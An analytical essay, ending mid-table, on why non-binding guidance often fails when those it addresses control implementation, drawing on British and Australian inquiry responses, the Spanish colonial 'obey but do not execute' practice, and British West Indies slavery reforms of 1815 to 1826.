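# Whether Non-Binding Guidance Holds When Those It Governs Control Its Implementation

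## Recommendation, endorsement and control of implementation

Non-binding guidance is a recommendation, code, circular or commitment with no legal penalty for not following it. Monarchs have sent it to colonial assemblies, ministries send it to town councils, and commissions of inquiry address it to the departments they have investigated. Since 2023, several governments have obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies that develop artificial intelligence. In each case, one body issues the guidance or obtains the commitment, and another decides whether to carry it out.

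Take an invented example. A national housing ministry recommends that every town council inspect the fire doors in the town's rented blocks once a year. The ministry employs no inspectors. The council votes the money, hires the staff and draws up their rounds, and if it does none of this, the ministry can write another letter. The ministry is the central authority, meaning the body that issues or obtains the guidance. The council is the implementing party: the body that the guidance addresses and that holds the staff, money, law-making power or machines needed to carry it out. (Political scientists model the arrangement as a form of delegation.)

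In practice, control of implementation is often split between several bodies. Australia's Disability Royal Commission, an inquiry into the abuse and neglect of disabled people, made 222 recommendations. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government releases response to Disability Royal Commission report* lists 84 as the responsibility of the federal government alone, 85 of the federal and state or territory governments jointly, 50 of the states and territories alone, and 3 of the federal government together with non-government organisations. A federal commitment therefore could not cover 50 of the recommendations and could cover only part of another 88.

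### Endorsement, implementation and effect

A formal endorsement is a public statement by the implementing party that it accepts the guidance. In the example, the council endorses the guidance by passing a resolution, and implements it when inspectors look at doors. The implementation rate is the share of recommendations carried out, as determined by a stated judge using a stated test. A figure such as "80% implemented" means little unless the reader knows who counted and what they counted as done. Effect is the change in conduct that would not have happened without the guidance, so a council that already inspected its doors every year can comply perfectly and show no effect.

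Each of these can occur without the next. Those who receive guidance may neither endorse nor refuse it. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British Parliament, covered ten inquiries in its *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018). One was the Leveson Inquiry into the press, which made 92 recommendations. The auditors could find no clear government response to any of them.

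British governments have repeatedly endorsed recommendations without implementing them. *Government to explore potential for 'wider reform' of inquiries system* (Markson, 2025) cites the 2013 inquest into the Lakanal House fire in London, whose recommendations the government accepted but did not implement. In 2014, a House of Lords committee reviewed the rules for running inquiries and made 33 recommendations, of which the government accepted 19 in whole or part (House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, 2023). By 2018, the National Audit Office found that the two responsible departments had fulfilled none of the commitments they had made since 2014 to improve how inquiries run, including one to finish and publish official guidance that had been in draft since 2012.

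In 2024 the Lords repeated 26 earlier recommendations. According to a summary by 2 Hare Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers, the government accepted ten in whole or part, held eight "under consideration", described two as already implemented and declined six. If all 26 came from the 2014 list, the government must have already accepted at least 12 of them in whole or part, because it had left only 14 of the original 33 unaccepted.

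The same reply probably contains a case of implementation without effect. For most of the eight recommendations under consideration, the government said either that they were already standard practice or that it was "minded to accept" them. Where a practice really was standard, the recommendation changed nothing. Parliament's select committees, which scrutinise government departments, produce many such cases. *The impact of house of commons select committees*, the Nuffield Foundation's summary of research led by Meg Russell at University College London, reports that around 40% of recommendations called for a small policy change or for the continuation of existing policy, which a department can carry out by doing nothing new.

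An implementing party may also reject a recommendation and quietly adopt it later, or change its conduct without adopting the recommendation. Russell's team counted "generating fear" among the ways committees influence government other than by having their recommendations adopted. A count of recommendations carried out would leave out officials who behave better because a committee might call them in.

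### Four kinds of reservation

A reservation is a stated limit on an endorsement. Four kinds recur, and they leave an outside observer with quite different things to check.

A party that accepts a recommendation in principle agrees with its aim but doesn't commit to any particular act. A council might agree that fire doors should be safe, for example, without committing to any specific work on them. At its weakest, acceptance in principle is a polite refusal. In 2014 the British government agreed with "the spirit" of a Lords proposal for a central inquiries unit, but said such a unit was neither appropriate nor necessary. The National Audit Office recorded that answer as a rejection, which seems right.

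In partial acceptance, a body accepts some parts of a recommendation in full and leaves out the rest. For example, a council might agree to inspect the blocks it owns but not those owned by private landlords. Partial acceptance is easier to check than acceptance in principle, provided that the council says which parts it has accepted.

Acceptance with modifications keeps the whole recommendation but changes its terms, so the council inspects every block once every three years instead of annually. The 2014 Lords committee wanted the government to publish its response to an inquiry within three months. The government accepted the idea but set itself a limit of six months. Eight inquiries concluded between then and the auditors' check in 2018, and the government had published a detailed response within its own limit for two of them.

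Acceptance with execution suspended leaves the text of the recommendation unchanged but postpones carrying it out. For example, the council adopts annual inspection in full, to begin when funds allow. The council itself normally decides when funds allow, and without a set date it never misses a deadline. The nearest category in the auditors' figures is "subject to wider reform", which covers 12 recommendations, all from the Harris Review of deaths in custody.

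Replies such as "noted" and "under consideration" are not endorsements, though press releases tend to list them alongside endorsements. The Department of Social Services announced in *The Australian Government releases its initial response to the Disability Royal Commission* that the federal government accepted or accepted in principle 130 of the 172 recommendations for which it had sole or shared responsibility, was still considering 36 and noted 6. The acceptance rate is therefore 76% if acceptance in principle counts. SBS News reported that the government accepted 13 of the 130 in full and 117 in principle, so the rate falls to under 8% if only full acceptance counts.

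Labels also vary with whoever writes the reply. The National Audit Office found no specific guidance on how British departments should respond to an inquiry, and its figures seem to reflect that. Eight inquiries in its sample made a total of 620 recommendations. It estimated that the government accepted 45%, accepted 26% in principle and 5% partially, made 2% subject to wider reform, rejected 7% and gave no clear response to 15%. The Mid Staffordshire Inquiry, into failures of hospital care, supplied 201 of the 281 outright acceptances, and without it the acceptance rate falls from 45% to 24%. The Baha Mousa Inquiry, into a death in British military custody in Iraq, received 72 acceptances in principle and one rejection. The labels are not enough to establish whether the Ministry of Defence was less committed than the Department of Health or its officials simply preferred the more cautious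 phrase.

### A worked count

In an example with invented figures, a central authority makes 100 recommendations. The implementing party accepts 70 outright, accepts 20 with reservations and rejects 10. It carries out 60% of the first group, 25% of the second and 5% of the third. It would have done half of what it carries out even without the recommendations.

| Response | Recommendations | Share carried out | Number carried out | Would have happened anyway | Effect |
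| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted outright | 70 | 60% | 42 | 21 | 21 |
| Accepted with reservations | 20 | 25% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rejected | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 100 | | 47.5 | 23.75 | 23.75 |

The fractions are averages over many such cases, although individual recommendations are often carried out only in part. Someone could honestly describe this record as 90% accepted, 47.5% implemented or about 24% effective.

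More generally, suppose that $n_k$ recommendations receive response $k$, that the implementing party carries out a share $p_k$ of them, and that it would have carried out a share $q_k$ without any guidance. With $N$ recommendations in total, the implementation rate is $\sum_k n_k p_k / N$ and the effect, as a number of recommendations, is $\sum_k n_k (p_k - q_k)$. The $q_k$ are hard to estimate. Setting each at half of $p_k$ is convenient but probably overstates the effect, because a council has good reason to accept outright what it was already planning to do. Suppose that it would have carried out 50% of the outright group unprompted and none of the others. The effect is then $7 + 5 + 0.5 = 12.5$, about half the earlier figure, while the implementation rate is unchanged. Estimating $q_k$ requires a comparison, such as with similar councils that never received the advice or with a record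 of practice from before it arrived.

A change in the mix of responses can be just as hard to see from the headline figure. If the implementing party moves 20 recommendations from outright acceptance to acceptance with reservations, and the share carried out in each group stays the same, the total "accepted or accepted in principle" remains 90, but the number carried out drops from 47.5 to 40.5. This calculation assumes that reservations cause recommendations to fail. Implementing parties could equally be attaching reservations to recommendations they would have neglected anyway, in which case the wording would not reduce the number carried out. Telling the two apart requires evidence on what reservations do, which exists for treaties, reviews and corporate codes.

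### Who counts, and what counts as done

Often only the implementing party knows whether a recommendation was carried out. The National Audit Office found that no organisation in the British government or Parliament was responsible for tracking inquiry recommendations. It found progress reports on each recommendation for four inquiries, but only general updates from ministers for three others. Six years later a Lords committee also complained, as Local Government Lawyer reported, that the government need not give reasons for rejecting a recommendation and that nobody systematically monitors those it accepts. In UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, the committee called failure to carry out recommendations, particularly accepted ones, "inexcusable". The UK Government conceded in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory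 Inquiries Committee report* that there had too often been too little transparency and accountability over accepted recommendations.

The best measurement of the error in self-reporting comes from medicine. *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) reviewed studies that had both asked clinicians whether they followed a guideline and checked by some other means, such as medical records, prescriptions or actors posing as patients. Ten studies gave usable comparisons, covering 37 clinical practices. In 87% of the comparisons, clinicians claimed more adherence than the check showed, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. An error of that size would turn the 47.5% in the invented record above into roughly 75%.

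Two of the exceptions in that review involved general practitioners who, the researchers thought, did not know about the guidelines, and who therefore had no standard to live up to when they answered. That fits the idea that the guidance itself inflates the reports, though two comparisons are very weak evidence. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since doctors sometimes examine a patient without recording it. It is also unclear how well the number applies to governments or companies. A ministry that publishes a progress report has more at stake than a doctor filling in a questionnaire, which should make the overstatement worse, but outsiders can check some of its claims, such as whether it passed a law, without its help.

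Early figures are also misleading because implementing parties take the easy recommendations first. SBS News described the recommendations that the Australian government accepted in full as mostly small. In the Nuffield Foundation summary, government accepted around 40% of select committee recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. Small changes fared better, though about a third of the calls for significant policy change still succeeded. If 40 of the 100 invented recommendations cost almost nothing and the council implements those in the first year, projecting that rate forward gives 100 by the middle of the third year. The true total stops at 47.5 because the other 60 cost money. A plain count also gives a redesigned form the same weight as a new inspectorate.

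The selection of recommendations can start before any are accepted. *Lord Bichard* (Allott, 2025) reports a Lords debate in which Bichard argued that inquiry chairs should not feel pressure to make recommendations that are "convenient" to officials. An inquiry that gave in completely to this pressure would recommend what the department already intended to do, so nearly all its recommendations would be implemented but they would change almost nothing. A high implementation rate is therefore weak evidence that guidance worked unless one also knows how much change it recommended.

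Vague recommendations cause a different problem, because the implementing party can declare them done. The British government's commitments of 2014 included both vague and specific ones. It promised to "build on and improve" its support for inquiries. The National Audit Office saw no evidence of improvement, but a minister could have cited almost any meeting or memo in reply. The specific commitment came from a Lords committee's request that every inquiry end with a paper on the lessons learned, which made it possible to check whether the document existed. Eight inquiries had concluded since the government's reply, and the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, could not produce an example from any of them. The failure is visible only because the request was specific, so an implementing party that expects to fall short has a good reason to prefer vaguer wording.

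A fair test of whether non-binding guidance holds needs recommendations precise enough for an outsider to judge, a date by which to judge them, and an estimate of what would have happened without them. Few historical records include all three, but many include enough to compare cases in which the implementing party controlled the staff and money throughout. These parties differed in whether they endorsed the guidance fully or with reservations, whether they reported on themselves or faced an outside inspector, and whether they expected a binding law if they did nothing. Which of these differences raises or lowers the share of recommendations carried out, and by how much?

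## Spanish America, 1542 to 1700: officials who obeyed orders without executing them

The kings of Spain sent formally binding orders to their officials in America. But those officials were an ocean away, they ran the courts and collected the money, and Castilian law gave them a respectable way to set an order aside. The Spanish case shows how local control can reduce an order to advice in practice, though it is not strictly a test of non-binding guidance because the orders were formally binding.

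### A legal procedure for not executing an order

The formula was "obedezco pero no cumplo", or "I obey but do not execute". It belonged to a legal remedy called supplication, in which subjects asked the king to withdraw or change his own command. Angeli (2012), in *Palabras que no fueron olvidadas*, reconstructs the procedure from letters written during a revolt in Peru in the 1540s. It ran roughly as follows:

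1. The official responsible for executing the order receives it and professes obedience to the king.
2. The people it would harm petition that same official, who examines their reasons and decides whether to go ahead.
3. If they persuade him, he suspends execution, and the petition goes to the king with the reasons.
4. The king withdraws the order, amends it or repeats it. If he has heard the petitioners and commands the thing a second time, they must comply.

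Petitioners had to profess obedience, because without it the petition became open rebellion. Among the reservations an implementing party can attach to an endorsement, only a petition like this suspends execution, and here the law supported it. Petitioners benefited even if they eventually lost, because they got the suspension at once, whereas in the Peruvian case the king took two years to answer.

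Castilians had used supplication since the Middle Ages. A 1567 compilation of Castilian law required officials to obey but not execute any royal letter that unlawfully harmed a party. The Crown itself took the practice to America. In 1508 the king acknowledged to Diego Colón, Columbus's son, that he might have signed some letters for the Indies while badly informed. Colón was to obey any harmful ones but report back before carrying them out. A 1509 order repeated the instruction.

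This practice rested on the doctrine that a king cannot will an injustice. If his order would do harm, someone must have misled him, and an official who held it back was serving his real intention. The doctrine suited a court that legislated from second-hand reports, and it let a king reverse himself without losing face, a point Angeli takes from the legal historian Víctor Tau Anzoátegui. In 1546, a lawyer in Peru named Rivera applied the doctrine to the laws that had set off the revolt. He wrote that the king's intention had been holy and good, but that friars who claimed to know Peru at first hand had misinformed him.

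The written limits were fairly tight. Under a 1628 digest of colonial law, ministers and judges were to hold back orders obtained by false statements or by concealing facts, and to tell the king why at the first opportunity. This did not protect an official who merely disliked an order, or who suspended it without writing to the king. Owensby (2015) notes in *The Theater of Conscience in the “Living Law” of the Indies* that the general compilation of 1680 also called on those who administered the law to be "men of good conscience", because the king had discharged his own conscience by giving them the duty of doing justice. An official could still decide in his own favour until the king's answer came.

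Officials could also hold back an order in good faith. In 1690 the high court in Mexico City sent a notary, Juan Rodríguez, to give the Spanish owner of a workshop possession of land that two Indigenous towns in Tlaxcala claimed. Rodríguez compared the boundary markers with the description in the order, could not make them match, and refused to "burden his conscience" by handing over the wrong field. The Spaniard went to find another notary. The towns petitioned the court, which withdrew its order and forbade the Spaniard to plough the land while the case continued, on pain of a 500-peso fine. They won the land in 1706. Rodríguez was executing a court's order and did not use the formula, but he reasoned in the same way that the people who issued the order had the facts wrong, which he could see because he was at the site.

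### The New Laws of 1542

The most important test of the procedure came from the New Laws, which Charles V issued in November 1542 and sent to several provinces at once. Spanish settlers in America held Indigenous communities under encomiendas, royal grants that entitled the holder to tribute, and in practice to labour, in return for protecting the people and teaching them Christianity. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas had told the king that the system was killing Indigenous people and would lose him his vassals and their rents. Solórzano Vega, in *Algunos apuntes sobre la implementación de las Leyes Nuevas de 1542*, thinks the second argument counted for a good deal at court.

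The English extracts in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* show that Charles V meant to be obeyed. He commanded that the ordinances be "kept inviolably as laws". Nobody could enslave an Indigenous person for any reason, including rebellion, and the courts were to free existing slaves unless the holder could show a legitimate title. Royal officials and religious houses had to give up their encomiendas immediately. No one could grant a new encomienda, and existing ones would revert to the Crown when the holder died. Where a settler held too many people, the courts were to take away the excess "notwithstanding any appeal or application", which looks like an attempt to rule out supplication in advance.

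Settlers objected that they had paid for the conquest themselves and would go home if they lost the labour. Even before the laws existed, the prospect of reform had made conditions worse for the people it was supposed to protect. Solórzano Vega reports that settlers in Guatemala suspected the Crown would take their slaves, so they worked them harder and branded them to prove ownership.

In New Spain, roughly modern Mexico, officials suspended the laws, and the dispute continued through petitions. Franciscan and Dominican friars asked the king to make encomiendas permanent so that the Spanish population would not leave. Support for encomiendas therefore extended beyond the settlers who earned income from them to friars from Las Casas's own order, the Dominicans.

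In Peru the first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, refused to suspend any of the laws. The four judges who were to govern with him wanted to study conditions there before acting. He quarrelled with them in Panama, left without them and enforced the laws as he travelled, while hundreds of petitions went unanswered. Gonzalo Pizarro, a rich encomienda holder and the youngest brother of Peru's conqueror, became the settlers' leader. In his letters of August 1544 he complained less about the laws than about the viceroy's refusal to receive any petition against them. He wrote that the settlers would comply if the king heard them and still insisted. The judges accepted the settlers' petition, but the viceroy would not listen to the judges either, and three of the four sided with Pizarro for at least part of the revolt. On 18 January 1546 Pizarro's forces won the battle of Añaquito and killed the viceroy.

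By then Charles had given way. On 20 October 1545, three months before the battle, he had revoked the chapter that banned new encomiendas and ended their inheritance. In February 1546 he wrote to Pizarro that Núñez Vela had displeased him and that the settlers had only been resisting the viceroy's harshness. His new envoy, the cleric Pedro de La Gasca, brought the revocation and a general pardon with him, so he did not have to decide whether to suspend the laws. Pizarro would not disband his forces. He told one of La Gasca's men in early 1547 that he did not trust the king, and La Gasca defeated him in battle in April 1548.

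Historians disagree about whether Pizarro's legal case was real. In 1977 Guillermo Lohmann Villena dismissed it as a set of obsolete medieval pretexts for treason. Angeli replies that the law of supplication was still in force, and that Charles and La Gasca both accepted the settlers' argument until the king granted what they asked. In Angeli's view, Pizarro became a rebel without legal justification only after that. The evidence that supplication was still in force is good, since the Crown had written the practice into its own orders. The conciliatory letters are weaker evidence, because a king who had lost control of a province had good reason to tell the man holding it that the conflict was a misunderstanding, whether or not he believed it.

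Guatemala is the most useful comparison, because there the head of the government changed while the settlers and most of the text of the laws stayed the same. A royal high court, the Audiencia, governed most of Central America. Its first president, Alonso Maldonado, had once seemed an ally of reform. As a governor in the 1530s he cut tributes and made a secret agreement with Las Casas to keep soldiers out of one region. He then married the daughter of the conqueror of Yucatán, whose family had mines and encomiendas to protect. In October 1545 Las Casas, by then a bishop, demanded that the court enforce the laws. Maldonado called him shameless and threatened to ship him to Spain in irons. Las Casas and another bishop accused Maldonado, his relatives and his servants of living off more than 60,000 Indigenous people. The bishops were his enemies, but a settler made similar accusations a few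 months later.

Even under Maldonado, the court's members did not all act together. Diego de Herrera, one of its judges, drew up registers of slaves and forbade their owners to sell them. He also investigated Rodrigo de Contreras, the governor of Nicaragua, whom the president protected. Herrera accused Contreras of moving encomiendas to his wife and children and backdating the grants to before the New Laws.

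Alonso López Cerrato replaced Maldonado in 1548 and took the opposite approach. According to a letter that Pedro Ramírez, another judge of the court, wrote in May 1549, Cerrato had quickly freed Indigenous slaves, punished settlers who took excessive tribute and abolished much of the forced carrying of loads. Ramírez had reason to praise him, since Cerrato had recently found him guilty on several charges but restored him to his post. In a letter of 1556, with Cerrato gone, Ramírez claimed much of the credit for himself. He put the number of freed slaves at more than 5,000 and assured the king that no settler took a grain of maize above the assessed tribute. But he admitted in the same letter that the judge on his annual tour could visit no more than a tenth of the district's villages, so Ramírez can't have known that the claim about the maize was true.

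Solórzano Vega is much more sceptical and concludes that the Crown freed the slaves in law but not in practice. The two accounts probably differ partly over what freedom means, because people who no longer had a legal owner could still face forced labour. Nobody left a count of how many of them did.

The revocation of 1545 left in place the ban on enslavement and the duty to set moderate tributes, lower than those that Indigenous lords had collected before the conquest. But after raids on villages in Chiapas, a royal order of 1558 made an exception to the ban, opening the way for war on the Lacandón people and the enslavement of captives. In 1559 an expedition commanded by Ramírez brought about 150 of them to Guatemala as slaves.

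### Useful flexibility or shelter for settlers

*Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), first published in English in 1960, argues that this gap between law and practice helped the empire function. Phelan borrowed his model from Andrew Gunder Frank's work on Soviet industry, where superiors imposed more standards than their subordinates could meet at once. Subordinates chose which standards to meet, but superiors could punish any failure, so subordinates had to keep guessing what their superiors really wanted.

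In Phelan's account, a colonial official might have orders to protect Indigenous people, raise revenue and keep the settlers quiet, and be unable to do all three. "Obedezco pero no cumplo" gave him room to choose. He remained answerable through the residencia, a judicial review of his conduct in office, and the visita, an inspection. The viceroy, the high courts, the treasury and the church could also each write directly to the Council of the Indies in Spain, which made it hard for any one of them to hide bad news. The king therefore received information from the provinces and kept the final decision. Phelan thought this explained Spanish rule better than the older assumption that the Crown had clear goals and its officials failed to carry them out.

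On the rival reading, the formula protected the people the laws were meant to restrain. *The Settlers, Rescript Government, and the Foundations of the Kingdom*, a history of early New Granada (roughly modern Colombia), describes a mechanism. Much colonial law consisted of royal replies to petitions, often in the petitioners' own words. Such a system easily extends a distant king's authority, because people want his rulings, but it works badly for any policy the petitioners oppose. New Granada's settlers obtained a two-year suspension of the New Laws. They also asked for their own Audiencia, partly to escape the governor who had been applying the laws. They got it, and its judges arrived with instructions to enforce the New Laws, although by then the king had revoked the inheritance rule.

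The case of New Spain doesn't settle which of these readings is right. The king received a petition warning that his law might empty the country of Spaniards, and he changed it. This was flexibility if the warning was true and shelter if the settlers were bluffing, and we can't tell which from their threats to leave.

In Peru the viceroy who refused to suspend the laws lost the province and his life, and the king blamed him for it. This is good evidence that the procedure was useful to the Crown, but much weaker evidence for Phelan's claim about information. Charles learned from Peru that the settlers would fight, which had no bearing on whether the inheritance rule was just or whether the encomiendas were killing people. Phelan also describes an empire that kept order without relying heavily on military force, but La Gasca still needed an army to end the revolt after granting the settlers'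 demands. He had told Pizarro that the pardon and the revocation would leave Pizarro's followers with nothing to fight for, so the concession may well have made the army's job easier.

The Guatemalan case supports both sides. Bishops and a dissenting judge bypassed Maldonado and wrote to Spain, much as Phelan's model predicts, and the next president, Cerrato, reversed his policy. The comparison is imperfect because Cerrato arrived after Charles had dropped the rule that settlers hated most. But freeing slaves was expensive for their owners, and Cerrato seems to have freed a fair number. Maldonado's record also shows that the system was most vulnerable where officials could intercept complaints. The review of his later conduct as head of the Audiencia of Santo Domingo established that he had seized the letters of people who wrote to the king against him.

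The two readings are less opposed than they look, since a Crown that wanted revenue and quiet could benefit from sheltering settlers. When the Crown did insist on obedience, its results were mixed. It gave up on inheritance within three years but had some success against slavery in Guatemala, probably because of its choice of president. Maldonado and Cerrato worked under the same ban, equally far from Spain, and the king could not watch either of them. But he could replace Maldonado with Cerrato, a power that a central authority lacks when the implementing party chooses its own leaders.

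## The British West Indies, 1815 to 1833: reform recommended to slaveholders' assemblies

Most of Britain's Caribbean colonies were older ones, such as Jamaica and Barbados, with elected assemblies modelled on the House of Commons and dominated by planters. The Crown could replace a colony's governor and refuse the assembly's bills, but it could not replace the assembly's members or make them pass a law. Britain had taken Trinidad, St Lucia, Demerara and a few others more recently from Spain, France and the Netherlands, and ran them as crown colonies. There the king could legislate by Order in Council, on his ministers' advice and without a vote in Parliament.

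In 1823 ministers recommended the same reforms in the treatment of slaves to the crown colonies and to the colonies with their own assemblies. A year later they began to impose the reforms on the crown colonies, while still only recommending them to the assemblies. The comparison is useful but biased. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, George Canning, the foreign secretary, started with Trinidad, a crown colony, partly because he thought its Spanish slave laws were much the mildest.

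### Slave registration, 1815 to 1819

Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807 but could not easily tell whether planters were still smuggling people in. A register would help it check by requiring each owner to list the people he held, with details such as name, age and country of origin, and to make a new list every few years. The owner would have to account for anyone on the second list who was neither on the first nor born since. According to the abstract of *Monitoring the Abolition of the International Slave Trade* (2012), James Stephen of the Colonial Office introduced the system in Trinidad, where registration began after 1813.

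William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, wanted every colony to have a register like Trinidad's, which he told the Commons in 1815 had already proved highly beneficial (Hansard). He introduced a bill that July but meant only to have it read once and printed, so that copies could reach the colonies before Parliament met again (Hansard). At Easter 1816 enslaved people in Barbados revolted, and planters blamed rumours about the bill. Wilberforce did not press the bill. Earl Bathurst, the colonial secretary, instead told the governors to persuade their assemblies to act, as he explained to the Lords in March 1817 (Hansard).

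Most of the assemblies passed registration acts. In 1817 the House of Commons printed *Colonial Laws respecting Slaves*, which has acts from Barbados, Jamaica, Antigua and Tobago and a bill from St Vincent. In 1818 it printed *Further Papers relating to the Treatment of Slaves in the Colonies*, which added acts from Dominica, Grenada, Montserrat, Nevis, St Christopher (St Kitts) and the Virgin Islands, for a total of at least ten assemblies in three years. The Bahamas resisted. In December 1816 a committee of its assembly resolved that nobody was smuggling slaves into the islands and that a register would therefore be unjust, according to a summary by the University of New Brunswick.

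Some of the acts worked badly from the start. Dominica had to pass a second act to extend the deadline and excuse owners who had missed it. The acts still reduced the pressure for a stronger law. In June 1819 the member who moved a new registry bill told the Commons that the colonial legislatures had made a wider bill unnecessary (Hansard). Parliament passed *An Act for establishing a Registry of Colonial Slaves in Great Britain*, which set up a registrar to receive copies of the colonies' returns. It also stopped people in Britain from buying unregistered slaves or lending money against them. Parliament could enforce these restrictions itself, because much of the planters' credit came from London.

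It is hard to say whether registration reduced smuggling. Wilberforce said in 1823 that the colonial acts were "altogether inadequate" and that he could not rely on them. A year later Canning was confident that nobody was importing slaves into the British West Indies. If Canning was right, the registers may have deterred smugglers, or there may have been few to deter. Planters had not expected the registers to weaken their long-standing explanation for the falling slave population, a shortage of women. But with the registers, Wilberforce could tell the House that women outnumbered men in every island except Trinidad, which made overwork and underfeeding more likely explanations.

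The Tanner Humanities Center describes fierce resistance to the register from planters, who saw it as interference in colonial society. The assemblies probably gave way because the register was fairly cheap, left their authority over enslaved people intact, and was the alternative to a bill they had already read. The reforms of 1823 had none of these advantages.

### What London recommended in 1823

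On 15 May 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's chosen successor, moved that Parliament declare slavery contrary to the British constitution and to Christianity, and abolish it gradually. He wanted every child born after a fixed date to be free. Canning replaced the motion with three resolutions, which the House passed without opposition. They called for "effectual and decisive measures" to improve the condition of slaves, looked forward to preparing them for civil rights, and promised to do so as soon as was compatible with the slaves' well-being, the safety of the colonies and the interests of private property. The resolutions set no date, and a reluctant planter could use any of the three conditions to justify delay.

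The instructions that followed were much more specific. Bathurst sent circulars to the governors on 28 May and 9 July. He later listed their contents for the Lords in eight parts (Hansard):

1. Provide religious instruction.
2. End Sunday markets, which took up the slaves' only free day.
3. Stop flogging women.
4. Regulate the punishment of men.
5. Stop sales that separated husbands from wives, or mothers from infant children.
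6. Protect slaves' property, with savings banks for their money.
7. Make manumission, the legal grant of freedom, easier.
8. Let slaves give evidence in court, under certain rules.

Planters had already agreed to most of this in London. Charles Ellis, a Jamaican proprietor, told the Commons that planters would accept a ban on whipping women and on using the whip to drive people at work, would give slaves' property legal protection, and would consent to every "fair and reasonable" proposal. But he warned that local conditions might require "modifications of detail" (Hansard). A year later, Bathurst reported that most West India proprietors in Britain accepted the principles, with some disagreement over testimony from slaves.

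Ministers had obtained this endorsement from Ellis and other proprietors in Britain, who owned plantations but did not run the assemblies that were being asked to enact the reforms. In 1826 Lord Ellenborough told the Lords that owners in Britain and owners in the colonies were subject to quite different local opinion, so what persuaded one group might not persuade the other (Hansard).

Wilberforce expected the assemblies to do nothing, and he cited two precedents. In 1797 Ellis himself had asked them to reform, arguing that Parliament would otherwise ban the slave trade, and Wilberforce said they had done nothing even under that threat. At about the same time Bryan Edwards, a historian and defender of the planters, had suggested that the assemblies would stop creditors seizing and selling slaves one by one if Parliament repealed an old statute that stood in the way. Parliament repealed the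 statute, but Wilberforce said that a quarter of a century later not one of the thirteen assemblies had acted.

Ellis admitted that the assemblies should have done more, but he thought the charge unfair. Jamaica had revised its slave code four times between 1801 and 1816. It had also funded a curate in each parish and required estates to report unnatural deaths to the coroner. A committee of its assembly had recommended a ban on the creditors' sales, but the assembly could not resolve the legal difficulties.

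Canning said he expected "full and fair co-operation" from the assemblies. If they resisted out of "contumacy" (stubborn defiance) rather than reason, the government would come to Parliament for counsel. This was a soft threat of legislation, because Canning did not say what law he would ask for or when, and ministers would decide which resistance was reasonable.

### Why the assemblies objected and why ministers waited

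The assemblies made the same constitutional argument that the American colonists had made. They held that Parliament could regulate the empire's trade, but that only a colony's own representatives could make its internal laws, since colonists elected nobody to Westminster. Parliament had partly conceded the point in 1778, when it gave up taxing colonies for revenue. Bathurst seemed to respect the distinction between trade and internal laws. He called Parliament's right to legislate for the colonies a question of great difficulty, and said that if force became necessary he might prefer to change the sugar duties.

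Planters also argued that Britain had encouraged slavery for its own profit, so it could not now make them pay for ending it. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that some colonies had once tried to limit imports of slaves and that Britain had stopped them. This was a decent argument for making British taxpayers share the cost, but not for making the slaves wait.

The argument from representation was weak because enslaved people, who far outnumbered whites, could not vote for the assemblies or for Parliament. An assembly could speak for the planters against Parliament but had no obvious right to speak for the people they enslaved. Wilberforce quoted the lawyer Samuel Romilly, who used to insist that enslaved people were the king's subjects and entitled to his protection.

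In March 1824 Canning told the House that Parliament could crush Jamaica by force, harass it through taxes and shipping rules, or keep up "temperate, but authoritative, admonition". He chose admonition because he thought that reform had to pass through the masters, who dealt with the slaves every day, and that a public quarrel might end in bloodshed. He also held that enslaved people were not ready for freedom. He said a man freed suddenly would resemble the creature in a recent novel, evidently *Frankenstein*, with a giant's strength and no sense of right and wrong. His caution therefore came partly from concern about who would carry out the reform and partly from prejudice against the people it was meant to help.

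Ministers held back even in the crown colonies, where they had full power. Bathurst explained that he had not imposed all the measures there at once because the contrast would have embarrassed the assemblies if they hesitated.

### What the assemblies had done by 1826

Ministers turned the recommendations into law for Trinidad in March 1824 and sent the Order to the other colonies as a model. Two years later Buxton presented a petition from London with 72,000 signatures and asked what had happened. Canning answered with figures for twelve colonies (Hansard). The table shows his figures beside the text of the Trinidad Order, as he had laid it before the Commons (Hansard), and the ministers' explanations of its later clauses.

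| Measure | Trinidad Order, 1824 | Canning's count of twelve colonies, 1826 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious instruction | Crown to provide it | 8, modified to suit each colony |
| Sunday markets | Closed at 10 a.m., with abolition to follow | No figure |
| Flogging of women | Banned | 5 |
| Whipping of men | Banned as a way of driving work; at most 25 lashes a day as punishment | 8 had new rules of some kind |
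| Marriage | Protector could overrule a master's refusal | 5 |
| Separating families by sale | Banned | 4 or 5, depending on the clause |
| Slaves' property | Protected by law | 8, with limits or under older laws |
| Savings banks | To be set up | 2 had accepted the clause; none had opened a bank |
| Right to buy one's freedom | Granted, at an arbitrated price | 1 |
| Slave evidence | Allowed with a clergyman's certificate | 7, some under older laws |

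Canning's figures overstate how far the assemblies followed the advice. Three of his twelve colonies, Demerara, Berbice and St Lucia, were crown colonies, so the five that had stopped the flogging of women may have included as few as two of the nine with assemblies. He also counted laws that predated the advice. He listed seven colonies as admitting slave evidence: St Vincent, Tobago, St Kitts, Dominica, Antigua, Grenada and St Lucia. In March 1824 he had already credited five of these with admitting it, under certain qualifications, and Antigua's was the only assembly to join the list in the next two years. A few of the others may have acted in the first months after the circulars, or widened their laws later, but the number that acted on the advice must have been well below seven.

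Buxton's own count was far lower. Apart from two trivial acts in Jamaica, he could find improvements only in Tobago, Barbados and the Bahamas. He added that these acts re-enacted the worst parts of the old codes and that the government had therefore refused its assent even to them. An assembly could thus "adopt" a measure without it applying to anyone on a plantation.

The next table shows what ministers and Buxton attributed to particular assemblies in the debates of 1824 and 1826. A gap means that nobody named a measure, and doesn't prove that the assembly refused it.

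| Assembly | Adopted | Altered, partial or refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antigua | Slave evidence | |
| Bahamas | | Marriage partly legalised; families protected from separation in court-ordered sales |
| Barbados | | Slave evidence against free people partly admitted |
| Bermuda | | |
| Dominica | Slave evidence; families kept together | |
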